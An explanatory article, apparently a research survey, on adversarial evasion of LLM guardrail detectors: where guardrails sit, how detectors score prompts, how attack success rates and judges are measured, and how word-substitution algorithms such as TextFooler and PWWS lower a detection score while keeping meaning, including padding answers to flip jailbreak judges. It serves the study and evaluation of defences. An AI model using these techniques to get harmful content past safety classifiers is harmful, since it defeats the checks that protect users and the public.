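# Adversarial evasion of LLM guardrails and what it costs the attacker

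## What is an LLM guardrail, and what does it mean to evade one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. That training can fail, so many companies add a guardrail, a system outside the model that inspects its inputs or outputs and can block them. The guardrail contains a detector, which classifies text as malicious or benign. An attacker evades the guardrail by altering a malicious text until the detector classifies it as benign.

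*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies more than forty published guardrails along six dimensions. The dimensions that matter most for evasion are where in the exchange a guardrail acts, how its detector works, and how much text the detector processes at once.

### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a shop runs a customer assistant, and a customer pastes in an email from a courier and asks for a summary. An input detector first checks the prompt. If it classifies the prompt as malicious, the system returns a stock apology and never calls the model. Otherwise the model receives the prompt, but may still refuse because of its own training. An output check then screens the answer before the customer sees it, and can replace it with the same apology. Some guardrails look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity while it processes the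 prompt. These require access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial model usually don't have.

An input check can block a prompt before the model runs, which saves computation, while an output check has to wait for the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that the same detector consistently added more delay when it checked outputs than when it checked inputs.

Larger applications have more points where a guardrail can block something. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) lists five in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval covers documents the system fetches for the model, and execution covers the tools the model can use. If the shop's assistant fetched the courier's email by itself, a retrieval check could stop the email without blocking the customer's question.

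Designers often stack checks so that a later one catches what an earlier one missed. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) pairs an input agent with an output agent, and in its tests the output agent caught jailbroken answers to prompts that the input agent had missed. Both agents were slow, with the input agent taking about 6.8 seconds per query and the output agent about 3.6.

An attacker therefore has to get past each check in the chain and the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model's answer is actually harmful.

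### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Guardrails screen for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model break its safety rules. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. Attackers often hide it in material the model will read, such as a web page. In the shop, a customer who tries to talk the assistant into producing forbidden content is attempting a jailbreak. If the courier's email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the customer's address to a stranger, that line is a prompt injection and the customer is the victim.

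Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, usually to steal data or trigger an action such as sending an email.

In practice, people use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also recognises "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker is the user and tries to override the operator's instructions. A jailbreak can do the same. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and he criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for classifying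 one as a type of the other.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are also hard to distinguish for a technical reason. An LLM receives instructions and data as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts it should follow. NIST compares this to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into a form. The same sentence can be a jailbreak when a user types it and an injection when it arrives in an email, so a detector that receives only the sentence can't separate the two.

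Detectors differ in whether they distinguish prompt injections from jailbreaks. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, but *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has only "benign" and "malicious". The second version of ProtectAI's detector targets injections, not jailbreaks, so Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) left it out of their jailbreak tests in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They call the boundary between the two attacks ambiguous but still measure them separately. This seems right, since a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

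### How detectors judge a text

The simplest detectors match keywords or fixed patterns. They take little compute, and anyone can see why they flagged a text, but they miss new phrasings. Most detectors now learn from examples instead.

A common design is a small fine-tuned text classifier. Developers take a compact language model, usually from the BERT family, that has already learned general patterns of language, and train it further on prompts labeled "harmless" or "malicious". Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of the size of the models it protects. It can process at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, it is meant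 for screening prompts, not answers.

Other detectors work on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents a point in a space, where texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. A second, simpler classifier learns which regions of that space are dangerous. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested this approach at NVIDIA on 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 known jailbreaks. For most of the embedding models, the best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. NVIDIA's jailbreak detector follows this design.

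The second classifier isn't strictly necessary. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, first train the embedding model to push harmful and harmless texts apart. They then group each class into clusters and keep the cluster centres as "prototypes". For a new text they measure the distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance d_b to the nearest harmless one, and compute

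score = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance. A text equally far from both gets 0.5. With T = 0.2, a text at distance 0.2 from a harmful prototype and 0.6 from a harmless one gets about 0.88.

A guardrail can also use an LLM as the judge, giving it the prompt and instructions on what counts as an attack. OpenAI Guardrails asks the LLM directly for a verdict and a confidence score. The system in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) makes the LLM first classify the intent, assess the possible harm and review its own reasoning. This longer procedure did better with every LLM in the comparison on F1, a measure that rewards catching attacks and penalises false alarms. *SelfGrader* (2026) instead computes a score from the numerical weights that the LLM assigns to a few possible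 answer tokens. LLM judges handle unusual phrasing better than a keyword list and can give reasons, but they use far more computation than a small classifier.

All of these can miss an attack because they check too little of the conversation. An answer in code words may look innocent to a detector that wasn't given the question in which the user set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, addresses this with "exchange classifiers". An exchange classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then judges each new stretch of the answer, as the model writes it, together with everything before it. To save compute, a later version of the system runs a lightweight classifier on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe", a very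 simple classifier that reuses the internal activity the model produces while answering.

Some guardrails track a whole session, since an attacker can spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. A few don't classify the original prompt at all. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes, runs each through the model and takes a vote over the answers, on the theory that small changes will break a finely tuned attack.

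### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors produce a detection score, which is higher when the text is more likely to be malicious. In Meta's examples, its detector gives the greeting "Hello, world!" a score of 0.001 and a blunt request to ignore earlier instructions and help with something unsafe a score of 1.000. The operator picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores above it.

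Real prompts also fall in between, where any threshold causes mistakes. The detector may block a harmless text, which is a false positive, or pass a malicious one, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

The false positive rate matters more than it might seem to because nearly all traffic is harmless. On Galinkin and Sablotny's test set, their best random forest blocked 0.92% of harmless prompts and missed 21.9% of jailbreaks, while the first version of Prompt Guard blocked 19.7% and missed 12.2%. At those rates, if a guardrail received 10,000 harmless prompts and ten jailbreaks, the random forest would catch about eight jailbreaks and block 92 harmless prompts. Prompt Guard would catch about nine jailbreaks and block nearly 2,000 harmless prompts.

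These rates depend on which prompts a detector is tested on, though. The random forest was trained on prompts from the same source as the test set. On a different collection, ToxicChat, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard missed 19%, with about 2% false positives.

Operators choose thresholds in different ways. Qiu and Li use validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues start from the refusal rate they can tolerate. They set the threshold of their first exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. In the two-stage system, the first-stage classifier, which uses less compute, can flag much more often, because a flag only triggers a further check.

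Some users can also face a higher error rate than the average. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues ran an earlier Anthropic system on ordinary users' chemistry questions. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

### Evasion

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, defines evasion as "manipulating input data to evade a trained classifier at test time". "Test time" here means the time when the finished classifier is in use. The attacker leaves the classifier as it is and changes only what it reads. (Corrupting the data from which a classifier learns is a different attack, called poisoning.)

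The practice is older than LLMs. Spammers have long disguised telltale words and padded their messages with innocent ones, and NIST dates the first research demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004. The general formulation comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017. They describe a classifier by a function g(x) that gives each input x a score, with negative scores meaning "legitimate" and the rest "malicious". Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker looks for an altered version x that

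minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the altered version has moved from the original and d_max is the most the attacker can afford to change.

The attacker minimises the score, rather than just getting it under the threshold, because a defender could block a narrow evasion by lowering the threshold slightly. The limit d_max keeps the attacker from changing the sample so much that the attack no longer works. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. In their experiments on malware inside PDF files, the attacker could add content but not remove any.

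The distance between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "Send the parcel" and "Don't send the parcel" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "The meeting is at five" and "We gather at 17:00" mean the same thing but share only the word "at". So we can't tell from the number of changes an attacker has made whether the new prompt still requests what the attacker wants.

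How the attacker searches for x depends on access to the detector. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With full access, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input.
- With access to scores, the attacker submits texts and sees the numbers that come back. There is no gradient to follow, but it is easy to see whether a change helped.
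- With access to the verdict alone, the attacker learns only "passed" or "blocked", and most changes have no visible effect.

An attacker can sometimes evade a guardrail without inside knowledge of it. NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind on classifiers in general typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also practise on a substitute detector and use the inputs that get past it against the real one, which researchers call transfer.

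Full access is usually called "white-box" and the other two levels "black-box", but usage varies. Hackett and colleagues call a detector white-box if it returns confidence scores. By that standard, five of their six targets were white-box, since anyone can download the underlying models, and only Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield was black-box. Access to the detector is also separate from access to the LLM. An attacker can study an open detector on their own computer and still reach the LLM only through a chat window.

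### Two readers of one prompt

In 2004, a spammer had to get an advertisement past a filter and then persuade a human, who could easily read it despite the misspellings. With a guardrail, the LLM takes the human's place. The detector and the LLM both process the altered prompt, so the attacker needs a version that the detector misclassifies but the LLM still interprets correctly.

This is possible because the LLM and the detector differ in ability. Hackett and colleagues point out that LLMs can make sense of heavily altered text, so the LLM may still understand an instruction after a change that hides it from the detector. NIST describes a similar gap within the LLM itself, whose general training covers a wider range of text than its safety training does.

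An LLM given the harmless request "sumarise teh couriers emial" will almost certainly comply. For a small classifier that learned mostly from clean text, the misspellings produce unfamiliar word fragments, and its score may rise or fall. If the sentence is scrambled further, the LLM eventually has to guess too, and it summarises the wrong thing or asks what the customer meant. An attacker has to get the classifier's score below the threshold before the text becomes too scrambled for the LLM to understand.

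The room for evasion presumably depends on how differently the guardrail and the model it protects interpret a prompt. An LLM judge as capable as the protected model should leave less room than an 86-million-parameter classifier, but probably still some, because working out what a prompt asks for is a different task from deciding whether it is an attack. An output check makes evasion harder still, because the answer must then be classified as harmless and still be useful to the attacker.

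## How is evasion success measured?

Papers on attacks against guardrails usually report an "attack success rate", but they define it differently. Some use the term for the evasion rate, which is the share of malicious prompts that get past the detector. Others use it for the joint success rate, which is the share that get past the detector and also achieve the attacker's aim. The joint rate can't be higher than the evasion rate, and it is often much lower.

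### Passing the detector and completing the attack

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, count an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as benign and forwards it. They don't measure whether the model then obeys, because that depends on the model and the application around it. Their aim is to compare detectors, and testing the whole system would mix the detector's misses with the model's refusals. This measure is reasonable for choosing a detector, but it does not show what the attacker gained.

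Wang and colleagues require the whole attack to work. Let P be the attacker's prompt, R the model's answer and G the harmful goal. If the guardrail inspects prompts, a jailbreak succeeds when

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true

where Assess is the guardrail's decision and Judge is a separate check on whether the answer meets the goal. If the guardrail inspects answers, Assess(R) replaces Assess(P). In their experiments the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. They report the evasion rate separately, under the name "pass guardrail rate".

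The two rates can differ widely. Wang and colleagues put Meta's Prompt Guard in front of Llama-3-8B and sent 315 malicious prompts in Bengali. The detector passed every prompt, but only 4.4% of the attacks worked. The same share worked with no guardrail, so the detector contributed nothing. The model itself stopped the other attacks by refusing or by giving answers that scored below 5. On average across nine kinds of attack, Prompt Guard passed 59.7% of prompts and 16.3% of attacks worked, compared with 23.7% for the model alone.

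When a guardrail checks answers rather than prompts, Wang and colleagues count only the harmful answers it fails to catch toward the pass rate, not refusals that get through. The pass rate then equals the share of attacks that succeed. For the guardrail GuardReasoner, both were 14.1% when it checked answers. When it checked prompts, its pass rate was 28.0%, but 13.5% of attacks succeeded. The pass rate alone makes checking answers look twice as effective, although about the same share of attacks succeeded either way.

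*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injections, distinguishes a looser and a stricter definition of a successful attack. Suppose an email tells a shop's assistant to send a stranger the customer's address in a particular wording. Under the looser definition, the attack succeeds if the assistant sends the address at all. Under the stricter one, it succeeds only if the stranger receives the exact text the attacker specified.

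### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 malicious prompts, and a detector catches 180 of them. After the tester alters the prompts, 80 get past the detector, including the 20 it had missed before, and 30 of those 80 still work as attacks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate before alteration | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Evasion rate after alteration | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Evasion rate among prompts first caught | 60 / 180 | 33% |
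| Joint success rate | 30 / 200 | 15% |

A paper could report an attack success rate of 40%, 33% or 15% without making an arithmetic error. The 33% best measures how the alterations affected the detector, because it excludes the 20 prompts that never needed altering. The 15% is closest to what an attacker cares about.

Even the 15% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the original prompts would have worked on the model with no detector. If 100 would have worked, the attacker has lost most of them, but if only 35 would have, the detector has made little difference. The source of the 30 successes also matters. If 15 of them were among the 20 prompts that the detector always missed, the attacker might have done just as well by sending those 15 unaltered.

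Some apparent successes would have happened without the attack. To correct for this, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran the same documents through two small models with and without injections, then subtracted the rate at which the target behaviour appeared without them. The injections that detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Nobody had altered these injections to evade a detector, so the result doesn't show how many altered injections would still work.

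A yes-or-no count also ignores how good the answers are, a loss that researchers measure separately as the jailbreak tax.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.15, the chance of at least one success in K = 10 tries is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. So a paper that allows ten tries could report an 80% success rate for an attack that another paper, allowing one try, reports at 15%.

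Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. (Resending a prompt that passed may help, because the model's answers vary.)

Requests also differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, 15% of requests work every time and the rest never do, so ten tries succeed no more often than one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a beta distribution, which describes how the chance of success varies across requests. With parameters of 0.3 and 1.7, many requests have almost no chance of success and a few have a high chance. The average is still 15%, but at least one of ten tries at the same request succeeds about 47% of the time. The 80% figure would hold for an attacker who picked a new request at random for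 each try, which someone who wants a particular answer can't do.

Learning could push the figure the other way, since an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested this with an attacker model that had ten turns per request and could see which of its earlier attempts had got past the monitor and which had jailbroken the target. In the initial experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have. The test used only one attacker model with one set of instructions, and a better attacker might learn more.

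### What a reported rate depends on

A detector that blocks everything has an evasion rate of 0%, so an evasion rate is informative only when reported with the detector's threshold and the false positive rate at that threshold.

The threshold alone isn't enough, because a score of 0.5 means different things in different detectors. Shire and Kim trained one type of classifier five times, changing only the random starting point. The best thresholds, chosen on validation data, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) concludes that results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 reflect where the threshold happens to sit more than how well the detector separates attacks from harmless text.

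A better practice is to fix the false positive rate and report how many attacks the detector catches at that rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses 1%, since most traffic is harmless. It sets its thresholds on the same harmless texts it tests on, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. An operator has to choose a threshold in advance, and it may give a different false positive rate on new traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore sets thresholds separately on curated harmless prompts and on prompts from real users, then measures the false positive rate on held-out prompts.

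A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per window or per document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* describes a detector that scans a document in short windows and flags the document if any window looks malicious. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length, by the same formula that gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts.

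Thresholds also don't carry over from one kind of attack to another. Biswas set the threshold of each of three released detectors to give about 1% false positives on a clean collection, then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the kind of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

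One attack can look better than another because it was given more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one called GCG. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

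They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2 and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

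Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing their budgets. At first, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in a story. When they gave the story attack five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They tested only 50 requests and didn't repeat the runs, but a gap that size is hard to explain by chance.

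Evaluations should count the queries used to search for a prompt as well as the answers obtained. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, which is 256,000 queries for one short addition to a prompt. Nobody else would see those queries on a downloaded detector, but a commercial service would probably notice them. This is one reason to report the attacker's access with each result. An evasion rate from an attacker who could read the detector's scores or compute gradients doesn't apply to one who sees only "passed" or "blocked".

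### How reliable are automated judges?

Measuring joint success requires judging whether each answer did what the attacker wanted. When there are thousands of answers, researchers nearly always use a program to judge them.

The crudest way to measure success is to search for refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with two other measures on eight jailbreak methods and three models, with no guardrail. For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%, and an LLM judge that rated how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but translated the request back into English.

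More sophisticated judges err too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six answers it flagged was harmless. Three LLM judges generally raised fewer false alarms, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. The LLM judges were small open models with untuned instructions, so a leading model would presumably do better.

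*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for judges, based on 6,642 human labels of answers from four models under several attacks. On a sample in which half the answers were harmful, judges were right only slightly more often than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers, agreed on only 45% of one set in this study. Combining several judges didn't fix this, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

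The samples explain at least part of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so "coin flip" describes accuracy only on the contested cases. But those cases inflate success rates. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. It sampled very many answers, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures would give an attack a 39.5% success rate after 50 independent tries, even if every try had failed.

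Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take the 80 prompts that passed in the worked example, of which 30 really did their job. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% would count 27 of the 30 successes and 10 of the 50 failures, and report a joint success rate of 18.5% instead of 15%. Comparisons suffer more when these rates differ from one model to the next. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

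An attacker can also fool a judge on purpose. Gao took answers that the judges had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part untouched. Every LLM judge changed its verdict on at least 57% of these answers, and one changed it on all of them. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%, but a gradient attack with full access to it succeeded on 21 of 30 answers. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and found the harmful content still present in every case. The weakness that distorts the measurement could also help an attacker get past a guardrail's output check, which is the same kind of classifier.

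Many attacks use a judge to guide their search, so the search may unintentionally settle on answers that the judge scores highly but that don't help the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final count. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't count harmful answers the judge missed, and it requires human labels from the same experiment.

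Human labels don't settle everything either, because people have to agree on what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to mark an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, so an attacker who receives useless instructions counts as successful. The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. *Beyond AUROC* audited two standard benchmarks and found that their labels didn't reliably track actionable harm, so it claims only to measure the detection of attack prompts, not the prevention of harm.

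### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

Many evaluations use a fixed test set of malicious prompts assembled beforehand. Shire and Kim's attacker, for example, draws on six kinds of injection and gets no feedback from the detector. Fixed sets take few resources to run and anyone can rerun them, so they suit comparisons between two detectors or two versions of the same detector.

Nasr and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attack prompts are a poor test of security. The prompts usually worked against earlier models, and developers often train their defences on similar examples, so a good result may only mean that the detector has learned to recognise the collection. In most of machine learning, a system that overfits is still useful on the cases it has learned, but an attacker will look for prompts outside the collection.

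They call instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence. Their standard comes from computer security and cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. A defence fails this standard if an attacker can break it in 24 hours on a cluster of processors. The argument is hard to dismiss because their own adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

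A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in cases where an automated search had failed. The results are also hard to compare across defences, because the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one and largely kept each defence's original benchmark. They warn against using the numbers to rank defences.

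They also deliberately set aside how hard each defence was to break. That makes sense for judging whether a defence is secure, but it leaves out how much effort evasion takes. A detector that fails after ten queries and one that fails after 100,000 would both count as broken under the stricter standard, but the second would keep out many more attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts. For a guardrail, the most useful plot would show the joint success rate of an adaptive attacker, with the access level and false positive rate stated.

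## How do the published algorithms lower a detection score while keeping the meaning?

Most of the algorithms that researchers have run against guardrails date from 2018 to 2020, before the guardrails existed. At the time, the usual targets were classifiers that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by topic. Hackett and colleagues later ran eight of these algorithms against prompt detectors.

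Nearly all the published algorithms work in two stages. They first rank the words of a text by how much each one influences the classifier's verdict. Then, starting with the most influential word, they substitute words that should mean the same and check the verdict after each change. They stop when the verdict flips or no words are left to try.

### A film review as an example

Suppose a very simple classifier gives "dreadful" a weight of −3, "dull" −2, "good" +1 and every other word in a review zero. It adds up the weights to get a total s, and converts that into a probability:

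P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^s)

The review "A dreadful, dull film with a good soundtrack" has a total of −4, so the classifier gives it a 98% probability of being negative. This probability serves as the detection score, with a threshold of 50%. The algorithm ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the probability falls.

| Review | Total | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 98% |
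| Without "dreadful" | −1 | 73% |
| Without "dull" | −2 | 88% |
| Without "good" | −5 | 99% |

"Dreadful" ranks first and "dull" second. Deleting "good" makes the review look worse, so the algorithm leaves that word alone.

In the second stage, the algorithm looks for near-synonyms with weaker weights. "Dire" has a weight of −0.5, perhaps because few reviewers in the training data used it. Replacing "dreadful" with "dire" lowers the probability to 82%. Also replacing "dull" with "slow" (−0.2) lowers it to 43%, and the classifier labels the review positive. A person still reads "A dire, slow film with a good soundtrack" as a bad review.

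Real classifiers can rely on a few words almost as heavily, even though they have no such list of weights and a word's influence depends on the words around it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier built on BERT, the kind of compact language model that many guardrail detectors now use. Their method, TextFooler, cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words in film reviews that averaged 215 words.

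The ranking matters most when the number of changes is limited. On one-sentence reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) set no such limit in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. In one of their tests, going through each review in reading order and choosing the most effective synonym for each word cut accuracy from 86.6% to 10.0%. Their own method cut it somewhat further, to 5.5%, but replaced 3.8% of the words instead of 15.1%. Without a limit, then, a good order mainly saves edits, and fewer edits should do less damage to the meaning.

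Success also depends on the direction of the change. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real news as fake, but much harder to do the reverse. Someone attacking a guardrail always has to change the label from "malicious" to "benign", which looks more like the hard direction. Success rates from film reviews, where the algorithms change verdicts in both directions, may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same algorithms work against a guardrail.

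### How the methods differ

The methods differ mainly in where they get their substitutes. TextFooler takes them from single-word embeddings that researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ren and colleagues' method, PWWS, looks up synonyms in WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. PWWS also ranks words for replacement differently, combining each word's influence with the effect of its best available synonym, so an influential word with no useful synonym ranks lower.

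A dictionary ignores context, so it might offer "broke" as a synonym for "poor" in a sentence about poor service in a restaurant. Two groups instead used BERT to find substitutes that fit the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place while BERT proposes alternatives, because if the algorithm hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well propose "dog". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word and relies on a later check to remove bad proposals. It can also insert new words next to the influential ones and leave the original words untouched.

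*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm instead of ranking the words. It starts with a population of copies of the text, each with a different random word replaced. Copies that do better against the classifier are more likely to become parents. A child takes each of its words from one parent or the other, and then one more word is replaced. The process repeats over many generations. TextFooler commits to each replacement before moving on to the next word, so it can miss combinations that the genetic algorithm would find.

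Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared this wider genetic search with TextFooler's search on the same film reviews, under the same rules about which replacements were allowed. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews but needed about 3,200 queries per review, while TextFooler's succeeded on 91.1% with only 77 queries per review.

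Misspelling methods, such as DeepWordBug and HotFlip, change characters within a word so that the classifier no longer recognises it. In the film example, a misspelt "dreadful" would have no weight, so the effect would be the same as deleting the word. The attacker doesn't have to find a synonym, and the meaning survives as long as readers can easily correct the spelling. However, Ren and colleagues point out that a spellchecker placed before the classifier can easily undo the change.

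### Gradients, scores and bare verdicts

The efficiency of a search depends on what the attacker learns from the classifier. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient, or slope, of the score. In the film example, the gradient of the total is the list of weights, so the attacker can tell which words matter and how any replacement will change the total without querying the classifier.

Gradients work very well on images because an attacker can shift thousands of pixels at once, each by an amount too small to notice. Gradients are accurate over such small steps, and the effects add up to a wrong classification.

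With text, there are no small steps. A classifier does convert each word into numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those, but the slightly shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any word. The attacker has to jump to a real word, and estimate the effect of the jump as

change in score ≈ (x′ − x) · ∂F/∂x

where x and x′ are the numbers for the old and new words, and ∂F/∂x is the gradient at the old word. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one word to the other. In a deep network it generally doesn't, much as the slope under a walker's feet says little about the height of the ground a mile away. Alzantot and colleagues add that a reader can notice every changed word, so spreading the attack thinly over the whole text isn't an option either.

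Ren and colleagues compared a gradient-based search of this kind with their own method, PWWS, which tries out replacements and reads the resulting scores. PWWS did far better on all six combinations of classifier and text collection they tested. On four of the six, the gradient-based search did about as well as choosing synonyms at random, or slightly worse. This doesn't show that gradients are useless for text, because the search used them in a simple way and was tested by researchers proposing a rival method. Jin and colleagues note that gradients make the first stage, finding the words that matter, trivial. In the second stage, when the search has to choose a new word, the gradient's estimate of the word's effect is unreliable.

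An attacker who can read scores can instead test each candidate replacement with a query, which shows its exact effect however far the new word is from the old one. TextFooler needs roughly two to eight queries per word of text. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the longer film reviews, TextFooler used 1,134 queries per review, BERT-Attack used 454, and the genetic method used 6,493.

The scheme fails at the first step if the attacker sees only verdicts. Deleting any single word from the example review leaves the verdict "negative", so the attacker can't rank the words. Replacing "dreadful" with "dire" also leaves the verdict unchanged, although it lowers the hidden probability by 16 points. The attacker gets a signal only after making both changes. If five words each had ten possible substitutes, an attacker who could see scores could test them one word at a time with about 50 queries,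 while one who saw only verdicts could need up to 100,000 to find the one right combination.

The papers on TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE and the genetic method all assume that the attacker can see the classifier's scores, though most call the setting "black-box". Their success rates therefore don't apply to a classifier that returns only a verdict.

### The constraints meant to keep the meaning

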